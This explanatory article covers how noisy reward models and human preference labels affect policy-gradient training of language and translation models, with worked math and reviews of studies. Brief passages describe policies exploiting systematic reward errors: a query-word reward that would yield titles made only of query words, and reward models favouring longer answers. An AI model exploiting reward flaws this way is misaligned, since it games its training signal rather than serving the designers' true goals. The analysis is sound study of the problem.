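# Noisy reward models: when reward noise stops a policy from improving, and what helps

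## How does a policy learn from a reward model?

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, that takes a prompt and an answer and scores how good the answer is with a single number. Developers use reward models to train other language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is an estimate of what people would prefer. Developers now also train heavily on automatic checks, which compare a final answer with an answer key or run the model's code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of how those checks go wrong.

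In both cases, the score is a proxy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true reward, which encodes what the designers want but which nobody can compute, from the proxy reward, which is used in training. Developers train the policy to increase the proxy reward and hope that the true reward rises with it. A reward model is noisy when the two differ. Some kinds of difference do more harm than others because of how a single training step is calculated.

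### Sampling and the update

The policy is the model being trained. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from its current probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers.

Textbook reinforcement learning deals with long chains of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. For language models, an episode is usually just one prompt and one answer, with one reward at the end, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *Back to Basics* for treating the entire answer as a single action and returning to REINFORCE, a simple method from 1992.

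REINFORCE works like this. Sample an answer, score it, and subtract a reference level, the baseline. If the result is positive, change $\theta$ so that this answer becomes more probable; if it is negative, make the answer less probable. The size of the change is proportional to the difference, which goes by the name of the advantage. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the rule in compact form, here with $r$ for the reward and $b$ for the baseline:

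$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The left side is the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. The right side is an average over answers that the policy samples, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. The average reward is a sum of probability times reward over all possible answers, which are far too many to list. The logarithm appears because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the gradient of that sum into an average over samples.

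The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the sampled answer. Probabilities add up to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero and the baseline does not change the average update. Its purpose is to make individual updates less erratic.

### A prompt with two answers

Take a prompt with exactly two possible answers, one good and one bad, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the good one. The true reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad. A single adjustable number describes this policy, the log-odds $\theta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A small increase in $\theta$ changes $\log p$ at the rate $1-p$ and $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $-p$. Write $\Delta$ for the proxy reward of the good answer minus that of the bad one. The average update is then

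$$p(1-p)(r_{\text{good}}-b)\;-\;(1-p)\,p\,(r_{\text{bad}}-b)\;=\;p(1-p)\,\Delta .$$

The baseline and the absolute scores no longer appear. The sign of $\Delta$ determines whether $p$ rises or falls, and the factor $p(1-p)$ scales how fast $p$ changes. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, because a policy that rarely produces the good answer is rarely rewarded for it.

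In practice, training estimates this average from samples. Suppose $p=0.2$, the scores are correct, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.2. One time in five, the policy samples the good answer, and the update to $\theta$ is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. Otherwise it samples the bad one, and the update is $(-0.2)\times(-0.2)=0.04$. Both updates raise $p$, and their average, weighted by probability, is 0.16, which matches the formula.

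The example is the smallest case of a setting that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses for any finite number of answers. When the answers have nothing in common, each answer's log-score in the policy grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. For the good answer in the example, that rate is again $p(1-p)\Delta$. In a real language model, all prompts and answers share the same parameters, so an update on one answer also moves others.

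### Where the scores come from

The usual raw material for a reward model is a set of comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge picks answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\;=\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

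A gap of zero means the judge is equally likely to pick either answer, a gap of 1 means the judge picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. To do this, they minimise the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to those picks. A pair adds 0.31 to this sum if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

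This already accounts for disagreement among annotators. Lambert describes the observed picks as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths, so a score gap of 1 should produce 27 dissenting votes in 100. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero. This choice doesn't affect the policy update, which also depends only on score gaps.

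InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, with several ranked answers to each, and the reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts. Developers freeze the reward model before the second stage. This matters for noise because the policy's answers gradually drift away from the ones that annotators compared, while the reward model stays the same. There are exceptions, such as the experiments in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) in which the team retrained the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data, because the old model might no longer be good enough to supervise the new policy. Even then, the reward model stays fixed between rounds of retraining.

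### Group comparisons and the KL penalty

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each answer. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1 and the rest have $-\tfrac13$ each. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat PPO, which trains a second network to supply the baseline, on every dataset and model they tried.

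*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and used 64 answers per question in its experiments. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In the same group of four answers, one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the other three get about $-0.58$. Lambert shows that without the division, GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's times a constant, which is three quarters for a group of four. When every answer in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt on that step.

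The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training maximises the reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. In the two-answer example, the odds of the good answer grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Starting from $p=0.2$ with $\Delta=1$, training would settle at 0.65 if $\beta=0.5$ and above 0.999 if $\beta=0.1$. Most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026, though Lambert notes that many developers who train on automatic checks have switched it off.

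### Three kinds of wrong score

Shang and colleagues define a reward error as any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward on an output. This definition covers at least three kinds of error that behave differently in training.

The simplest kind of noise is fresh and random: each rating equals the true reward plus an independent random amount that averages zero. Ratings from a person whose judgment varies from day to day are roughly like this, as are those from a language model judge that samples its verdict. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, rating each answer in the example once puts the bad one ahead about 36% of the time. Averaging 100 ratings of each reduces that to about 0.02%. Training does this averaging implicitly over its many samples, though the noise slows learning somewhat.

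Random flips affect scores that can only be right or wrong. A checker's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it passes, and its false negative rate is the share of correct answers it fails. If the chance of a flip depends only on whether the answer is correct, the average score is the true score scaled down and shifted. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, the good answer averages 0.8 and the bad one 0.1. The gap $\Delta$ falls from 1 to 0.7, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. Gupta and Joshi call this number $J$, also known as Youden's index. A perfect checker has $J=1$, and one that does no better than chance has $J=0$.

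The effect of flipped rewards depends on whether the flips are independent. An experimenter can randomly decide whether to flip the reward for each answer separately, or decide once per question and flip the rewards for all the answers in its group. In the second case, a flipped group as a whole pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and only the rewards on other questions can outweigh it.

A frozen reward model makes a different kind of error, because it always gives the same prompt and answer the same score. Suppose it gives the good answer 0.4 and the bad one 0.7. Then $\Delta=-0.3$, the average update is $-0.3\,p(1-p)$, and without a KL penalty training drives $p$ toward zero. Scoring the answers again doesn't change their scores, and larger batches only estimate the wrong direction more precisely. A fixed error that keeps the answers in the right order, such as scores of 0.6 for the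 good answer and 0.5 for the bad one, only slows the increase in $p$.

Automatic checks can also make the same error repeatedly. A string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2" will reject it every time. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of one checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Setting a judge model to always pick its most probable verdict, a common way to steady its ratings, removes the random variation, but the judge then repeats any mistake that remains.

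We call a frozen reward model's errors noise mostly because they come from chance in the comparisons used to fit it. Suppose annotators judge the two answers with a true gap of 1, so that each comparison favours the good one with probability 0.73, and the developers fit the two scores to just five comparisons. About one time in eight, the bad answer wins the majority by luck. If it wins three to two, the fitted gap is $\log\tfrac23\approx-0.41$. With 51 comparisons, the bad answer would win the majority less than once in a thousand fits. The error varies randomly across possible reward models, each fitted to its own five comparisons, but the developers train against only one, and its error is constant once they freeze it.

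A reward model's errors can also look random from one answer to the next. Its scores fall both above and below the true reward, so some of the errors cancel over a fixed set of answers. But training changes the set, because each update raises the share of answers that the reward model scores too high. A real reward model also extends what it has fitted to similar text, so one mistake usually affects a whole class of outputs. An error tied in this way to some property of the prompt or the output is a systematic error. It becomes exploitable when it rewards bad answers that the policy can learn to produce.

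## Has human feedback been too noisy to learn from?

In 2018, two studies trained machine translation models on ratings from real people, but only one got an improvement. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings from eBay shoppers and got no improvement. The other study, which shared two authors with the first, got a clear improvement from ratings of only 800 translations.

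### Star ratings at eBay

eBay translates product titles automatically. A shopper on its Spanish site could hover over a title to see the English original, then rate the translation from one to five stars, with no guidance on what each number of stars meant. The log covered 69,412 titles. About a third of them had more than one rating, and half had five stars.

Kreutzer and colleagues asked three bilingual annotators to rate 1,000 of these translations again. Their average ratings were almost unrelated to the shoppers', with a rank correlation of −0.05 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering). In one case, shoppers gave a translated list of bean varieties one star and the annotators gave it 4.66. The annotators also hardly agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Three more annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and endorsed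 only 42.3%, mostly the high ones.

These figures are slightly weaker evidence against the shoppers' ratings than they appear. This version of kappa counts four stars and five stars as a complete disagreement, and the shoppers' ratings would correlate poorly with those of unreliable annotators even if the shoppers had rated well. The training runs are better evidence of whether the feedback was too noisy to learn from.

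The model had learned from 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles. It started at 28.38 BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference. The rated translations came from an earlier eBay system, so the team had no ratings for the new model's own outputs. They trained on the logged translations and ratings instead, using each rating's distance from the running average as the reward and a control variate to steady the updates. BLEU ended at 28.19, both with the real ratings and when they repeated the training with the ratings shuffled among the translations.

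Shuffling keeps the mix of high and low ratings but breaks the link between each translation and its rating. The model did equally well without that link, so the real ratings had contributed nothing.

The method could learn from better feedback. When the team replaced the star ratings with automatic scores, which compare each translation with a human reference, the same procedure reached 30.19 BLEU. Shuffling those scores brought the result back to 28.20. The automatic scores were closely related to BLEU, so this is about the easiest feedback possible, but the test indicates that the problem was the star ratings.

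The team also trained a small network to predict ratings so that they could score new translations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the automatic scores and only 0.12 with the star ratings. Training with the star predictor raised the predicted reward by 1.49 points, from 53.93, but BLEU stayed about the same, at 28.41. The predictor scored translations with major faults far too highly.

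So random noise may not have been the only problem. The shoppers' star ratings could also have reflected the photo, the product or the purchase as a whole, and the team had no way to separate these from the translation. If so, more ratings would have measured shoppers' satisfaction more precisely without showing how good the translations were.

### A reward from search queries

eBay's search log was more useful. When a shopper types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds matching products and shows their titles translated back into Spanish. A click suggests that the product fits the query, so a good translation of its title should probably use the shopper's own words. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 clicks and rewarded each word in a translated title that also appeared in the query. One shopper, for example, searched for a *candado* (lock) and clicked on a title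 that eBay had translated with *cerradura*, another word for lock. The reward favours *candado*.

They combined this reward with ordinary imitation of the logged translations. Comparing the result with imitation alone helps show how much the feedback mattered. Query recall here is the average share of a translated title's words that match the query.

| Training | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
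| None (starting model) | 28.38 | 45.96 |
| Imitate all star-rated translations | 34.47 | 62.92 |
| Imitate only five-star translations | 34.35 | – |
| Imitate a random subset of the same size | 34.16 | – |
| Imitate all translations in the search log | 34.39 | 63.21 |
| Search log plus query reward | 34.52 | 68.12 |

Nearly all of the 6-point gain in BLEU came from exposure to product titles, which the model had never seen before. Choosing the five-star translations did not help significantly compared with choosing at random. The query reward added only 0.13 BLEU to imitation of the same log. Its contribution to query recall was larger: about 5 of the 22 points gained. (The paper's text gives the total gain as 12 points, but its own results table shows 22.)

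Query recall was also the quantity being rewarded, so some increase was to be expected. The reward was exploitable, so the team had to keep the imitation term. Without it, the model would have learned to write titles made up only of query words.

### Ratings of TED talks

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected ratings under better conditions for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. "Bandit" feedback is a score for the one output shown, with no information about the alternatives. Sixteen university students fluent in German and English rated 800 translations of sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, 200 of them twice.

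Agreement was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some of the disagreement came from raters using different parts of the scale, so Kreutzer and colleagues standardised the ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, which raised alpha to 0.28. When the same person rated the same translation twice, alpha averaged only 0.40. A separate group of 14 students compared pairs of translations instead of rating them one at a time, and their agreement was no better, at 0.24.

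But there were many raters, and averaging their ratings helps a great deal when their errors are independent. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is $\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.28$ and all 16 raters scoring every translation, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.86. Most of the eBay titles, however, had only one rating.

The team used the averaged ratings in two ways. One method trained the model directly on the 800 logged translations, as at eBay. The other fit a reward estimator to the ratings, then used it to score new translations from the model. The team repeated both methods with clean automatic scores in place of the human ratings. The starting model had a BLEU score of 27.0.

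| Source of reward | Human ratings | Clean automatic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Logged scores for 800 translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Estimator fitted to those scores | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Exact score for every new translation | – | 32.5 |

Replacing the human ratings with clean scores made almost no difference. What mattered much more was how many translations had a score at all.

Training on logged ratings can only raise or lower the probability of 800 fixed translations, and the model overfits to them. An estimator can score anything the model writes, so the team sampled five translations of each sentence. The model could then learn which of its own current translations were better, even for sentences that nobody had rated. The estimator was crude. Its rank correlation with a standard measure of translation errors was only −0.22 (it should be negative, since better translations have fewer errors).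 But a weak signal can still favor better translations on average if there is enough of it.

The estimator could score any number of translations, but its scores carried limited information because they all derived from a small set of examples. Its errors were also fixed, and the team sampled cautiously to keep the model close to text that the estimator could score accurately. The run that reached 32.5 instead compared every new translation with a human reference, drawing on a training set of 153,000 sentences, so its scores stayed accurate however much the model changed. Those scores also measured nearly the same thing as BLEU, which probably explains some of the difference.

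The human ratings may account for only part of the gain from 27.0 to 28.1. Because 800 translations are so few, the team also trained the estimator on automatic scores for 90,000 translations from other domains, and they did not compare it with an estimator trained on those scores alone.

### Simulated raters

A year earlier, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber had reached an optimistic conclusion about noisy raters in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017). They treated automatic scores as the true ratings, distorted them in ways that people might, and trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English models on the distorted scores. With undistorted scores, one pass through the data raised the average sentence-level BLEU by 2.8 and 1.1 points respectively.

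Coarse ratings did little harm. Rounding the scores to six levels did not hurt the models, and with just two levels, 0 and 1, they still gained at least a point. Skewed ratings also did little harm unless the skew was extreme. To simulate a harsh rater, Nguyen and colleagues raised each score to a power. The fourth power, which shrinks a score of 0.3 to 0.008, cut the Chinese model's gain by 35%, but most of the milder settings preserved at least 90% of it.

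Random variation was the most damaging. To make it realistic, they fitted it to crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 translations, in which a translation that averaged 50 out of 100 could easily get individual ratings from 20 to 80. Variation of that size cut the gain by about 30%. Larger amounts cut it further, but the models still improved.

None of these distortions is much like the noise in the eBay star ratings. The random variation averages out over many ratings, and the skew never ranks a worse translation above a better one. Real noise probably depends on the input, as the paper notes in a footnote, but the simulation left that out. So the results support only the narrower claim that this kind of training can work with very inconsistent raters, provided that their average rating still follows translation quality.

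### How reliable are preference labels now?

Annotators also disagree when they compare answers from language models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators favoured different answers in 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. The kappas were 0.27 and 0.39, even when weighted to penalise small disagreements less than large ones. Most of the disagreement came from vague prompts or from taste, such as how long an answer should be. Mistakes in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. When annotators want different things, a developer can collect more votes to learn which preference is more common, but there may be no correct label to recover.

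Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's set of about 40,000 comparisons. The researchers screened their annotators carefully, but they also collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement after filtering and can't be compared with the unfiltered figures. A policy will still get prompts like the ones they dropped, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

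It is easier to measure disagreement with a label than to establish that the label is wrong. The most heavily audited dataset is HH-RLHF, about 160,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic released in 2022. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge a random sample of the dataset's labels, showing it a similar comparison alongside each one. *RLTHF* (2025) counted the labels that contradicted a trained model's preferences. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels at odds with a classifier's predictions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose between the answers again.

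| Check on HH-RLHF | Share of labels in dispute |
|---|---|
| AI judge, random sample (Song and colleagues) | 15% (training set), 18% (test set) |
| Trained model's preferences (*RLTHF*) | 25% |
| Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 39% |
| New human choices (Wu) | 44% |

None of these is a clean measurement of the error rate. When Song and colleagues gave 450 suspicious test pairs to AI judges from three companies, all three agreed on only 48% of them. The Cleanlab figure is probably too high, because Pan and colleagues treated each answer as a separate item. If both answers in a pair are good, one is still labeled "rejected", and a program that checks each answer separately can count that label as a mistake. The people in Wu's study also made mistakes.

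Wu also cites a 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and the researchers and annotators miss it independently and equally often. An error rate of $e$ then gives agreement of $(1-e)^2+e^2$, which equals 0.63 when $e$ is about 0.25. Random flips at that rate leave $J$ at about 0.5, so the average label still favours the better answer, but half as strongly as it would without errors. By this estimate, even HH-RLHF is not too noisy to learn from.

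There is some direct evidence that correct labels outweigh wrong ones in training. Song and colleagues trained a model on the whole dataset with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model agreed with 71% of the clean labels but only 41% of those that the AI judge had called wrong. The test is partly circular, because they had used the same base model to pick the suspicious labels that the judge checked.

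Averaging over many labels doesn't remove errors that share the same bias. Cleanlab isn't much help in finding these errors, because it flags labels that break the pattern in the data, and a shared bias is part of that pattern. It flagged only 6% of UltraFeedback, even though the dataset was labelled by GPT-4, which Wang and colleagues point out tends to prefer its own answers.

People's errors can also be biased in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that when one person rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in another. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Averaging would fix this inconsistency if it were the only problem, but in the second dataset, where people rated how harmful a prompt was,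 the less consistent annotators also gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be an artefact, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, the verdict depends on which annotators a developer keeps, and hiring more of the same mix would not change that.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, the usual test, is a poor guide to how much damage noise has done. Wu flipped HH-RLHF labels at random and trained reward models on the result. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average score gap between the better and the worse answer was much more sensitive. It halved when Wu flipped 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Flipping half the labels left no information about quality in the data, but the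 reward models still tended to score longer answers higher. Wu also used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers. The winning score rose with the number of answers, even for the model trained with half the labels flipped. A reward model trained on the original labels rated that model's picks no better than randomly chosen answers.

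## How does random noise slow or stop improvement?

Raters who are merely inconsistent, like those Nguyen and colleagues simulated, make each policy-gradient update less reliable but do not change the average update.

Let each rating be the true reward $r$ plus an error $\epsilon$ that averages zero for every answer and has variance $\sigma^2$. Write $u$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction of change in the parameters that makes the sampled answer more probable. One sampled answer then gives the update

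$$g=(r-b+\epsilon)\,u=(r-b)\,u+\epsilon\,u .$$

The term $\epsilon u$ averages zero, because $\epsilon$ averages zero whichever answer the policy samples. The expected update is therefore the same as with exact rewards. The variance, added up over all the parameters, is larger:

$$\mathrm{Var}[g]=\mathrm{Var}[(r-b)\,u]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2 .$$

The first part of the variance exists even with exact rewards, because the policy samples its answers at random. Reward noise adds a second part, equal to the noise variance times the mean squared length of $u$. Averaging over $N$ independently rated answers divides both parts by $N$. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *On Training in Imagination* for tasks with a noisy reward at every step. The extra variance in that setting is at most proportional to the number of steps and shrinks as the number of sampled runs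 grows.

### Signal and noise in one update

The signal-to-noise ratio of an update is the squared length of the average update divided by the variance. In the two-answer example, let $D$ be the true reward of the good answer minus that of the bad one. The average update is $p(1-p)D$. Since $u$ is $1-p$ for the good answer and $-p$ for the bad one, its mean square is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$. Counting only the reward noise, a batch of $N$ rated answers has the ratio

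$$\frac{\big(p(1-p)D\big)^2}{\sigma^2p(1-p)/N}=\frac{N\,D^2\,p(1-p)}{\sigma^2},$$

and signal equals noise when $N=\sigma^2/(D^2p(1-p))$. With $\sigma=1$, the batch sizes are as follows.

| Reward gap $D$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.05$ or $0.95$ | $p=0.01$ or $0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 530 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 2,100 | 10,100 |
| 0.05 | 1,600 | 8,400 | 40,400 |

With the average reward as the baseline, the random choice of answers adds fewer than 100 to any of these numbers.

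Even when the signal is as large as the noise, as in a batch of 400 at $p=0.5$ and $D=0.1$, the batch still lowers the probability of the good answer about 16% of the time. The figure is about 2% for a batch of 1,600 and 48% for a single rated answer.

*Drowning in Routine* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses the square root of this ratio. It credits Roberts and Tedrake (2008) with showing in experiments that the ratio tracks how well a policy learns from a fixed number of evaluations.

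### Rare answers, small differences and late training

The formula divides by $D^2$, so halving the quality gap $D$ between two answers quadruples the number of ratings needed to tell them apart. This can make it harder to improve a model that is already good, because most of its answers to a prompt may be close in quality.

Learning is also hard when good answers are rare, because at $p=0.05$, 19 ratings in 20 go to the bad answer. Such prompts are common in practice. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got no correct answer on about 34% of them, and one with 7 billion got none on 25.8%. They also derive an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio with a perfect checker, $4Np(1-p)$ whenever $p$ is below a quarter or above three quarters. The ratio is therefore already low when good answers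 are rare, and reward noise lowers it further. Their preprint has carried a notice since September 2025 that results may change, but the limit agrees with the two-answer example, where exact rewards give a ratio of $Np(1-p)/(1-2p)^2$.

Late in training, when the policy gives the good answer 95% of the time, the average update is as small as it was at 5%. The policy needs just as many ratings to follow that update and has less left to gain.

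The example understates one thing about real models. It has a single adjustable number, so sampling the good answer and sampling the bad one both push that number the same way. A language model has billions of parameters and each answer pushes them in its own direction, so updates vary a great deal even when the rewards are exact. Suppose $u$ is about equally long for good and bad answers, and the average update is short by comparison. The total variance is then roughly $(V+\sigma^2)\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2$, where $V$ is the variance of the true reward over the answers the policy samples. Reward noise multiplies the number of samples needed by about

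$$1+\frac{\sigma^2}{V}.$$

For answers that are either right or wrong, the variance of the reward is $V=p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a right answer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 doubles the number of samples needed at $p=0.5$ and multiplies it by about 6 at $p=0.05$. A theorem in *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, also relates the variation in reward to the noise. For a group of $G$ answers, the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio is at most $\sqrt{G}$ times the standard deviation of the reward across answers, divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

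### What a fixed budget and a fixed step size do

A policy can improve even if some updates are wrong, because errors cancel over many updates. Let $\alpha$ be the step size, which multiplies each update before the developer adds it to the parameters, and suppose it is small enough that $p$ hardly changes during a short run. After $n$ rated answers, the log-odds of the good answer have risen by $\alpha n\,p(1-p)D$ on average, with a random displacement of about $\alpha\sigma\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. The ratio of the average rise to the random displacement doesn't depend on $\alpha$. With 100 ratings, $D=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.5$, 31% of runs therefore leave the policy worse than it started, whether the developer splits the ratings into one batch or a hundred. An experiment of that size could easily show no gain from a reward that is correct on average.

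Over longer runs the step size does matter. Each update moves the log-odds up by $\alpha p(1-p)D$ on average, with variance $\alpha^2\sigma^2p(1-p)$. This is a random walk with an upward drift. If the steps are small, the chance that such a walk ever falls a distance $h$ below its starting point is about

$$e^{-2Dh/(\alpha\sigma^2)} .$$

Falling from $p=0.5$ to $p=0.05$ is a distance of 2.94. With the same $D$ and $\sigma$, the chance of falling this far is 0.3% at a step size of 0.1 but roughly one half at a step size of 1. A policy recovers slowly from $p=0.05$ because $p(1-p)$ is five times smaller there than at the start.

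The exponent depends on the ratio of $D$ to $\alpha$, which suggests that the largest safe step should be proportional to the gap. *Does stochastic gradient really succeed for bandits?* proves this for two answers. In this literature, a bandit is a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and noisy rewards, and regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best answer. If the step is below a threshold proportional to the gap, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but above that threshold it can grow as a power of that number on some problems.

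The safe step size can be much smaller when there are more answers. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1, the second-best has $1-D$ with $D$ small, and several others have 0. While the poor answers are still common, the top two are both far above average, and the policy gradient raises each in proportion to its current probability. If noise makes the second-best answer slightly more probable than the best, the gap between them grows, even though the second-best has a lower reward. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows that a step size of order $D^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, is small enough to prevent this. Earlier work by Lattimore (2026) on a continuous-time version found a problem on which regret grows linearly with time unless the step size is of order $D^2$.

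These are worst cases, and an ordinary problem may tolerate much larger steps. *Small steps no more* (2025) reports a test with four answers and a gap of 0.15, in which all ten runs converged quickly with steps of 1 and 10. The earlier theory had covered only steps below 0.00007. Steps larger than 10 led to long plateaus, for reasons that remain unclear.

The same work proves that a policy trained with any constant step size eventually reaches the best answer, if there is a single best one. Noise usually stops a fixed-step method from settling, but *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) explains that the noise in these updates shrinks as progress slows. When $p$ approaches 1, the policy almost always samples the good answer, for which $u$ is close to zero, so even a badly wrong rating hardly changes the policy.

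A KL penalty changes this, because the best policy under the penalty keeps some probability on the bad answer. With a reference policy at $p=0.5$, a gap of 0.1 and $\beta=0.05$, the optimum is at $p=0.88$. There $u$ stays well away from zero, so noise keeps moving the policy. With one rating per update and small steps, the log-odds fluctuate around the optimum with a variance of about $\alpha\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. For $\alpha=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, $p$ spends most of its time between about 0.84 and 0.91. The penalised objective stays below its maximum on average, and more training at the same step size doesn't help. Halving the step size roughly halves the shortfall, but the policy takes longer to get near the optimum.

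### How noise changes along a training run

Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the noise exactly instead of estimating it from samples, which is possible for simple control problems such as steering an object by choosing its acceleration. The policy is Gaussian, meaning that it computes a mean action and adds random variation from a bell curve whose spread it also learns. They used the inverse ratio, variance divided by squared signal, and found that it typically rises as the policy approaches the optimum.

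The reason is the spread of the bell curve from which the policy draws its actions. In these problems, random variation in the actions lowers the reward, so the best policy has none, but REINFORCE learns from that variation. In the one-step case, when the spread is small compared with the variety of starting positions, halving the spread quadruples the noise-to-signal ratio.

The experiments compared three ways of training from the same starting policy. Training with the exact gradient reached the optimum smoothly. Ordinary stochastic gradient steps and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, did well early on and then oscillated, even with 1,024 sampled runs per update.

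With 64 runs per update and a larger step size, some training collapsed. Near the optimum, one inaccurate update shrank the spread, which made the next updates noisier, and performance dropped sharply. A larger batch delayed the collapse, and using the exact gradient prevented it. This is good evidence that estimation noise caused the failure, since the problem was otherwise the same.

Han and Yang also used PPO to train simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a running cheetah. Drops in performance coincided with jumps in the noise-to-signal ratio. This is weaker evidence because the drops could have caused the noise, and because they had to estimate the ratio from samples. In their own tests on a small problem, such estimates failed to follow the exact value even with ten minutes of sampling per update.

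None of these experiments added noise to the rewards, and none used a language model. All the noise came from random actions and starting positions, and except in the robot tests the estimator was plain REINFORCE with no baseline. (Baselines can reduce the problem, but an inaccurate one may not remove it.)

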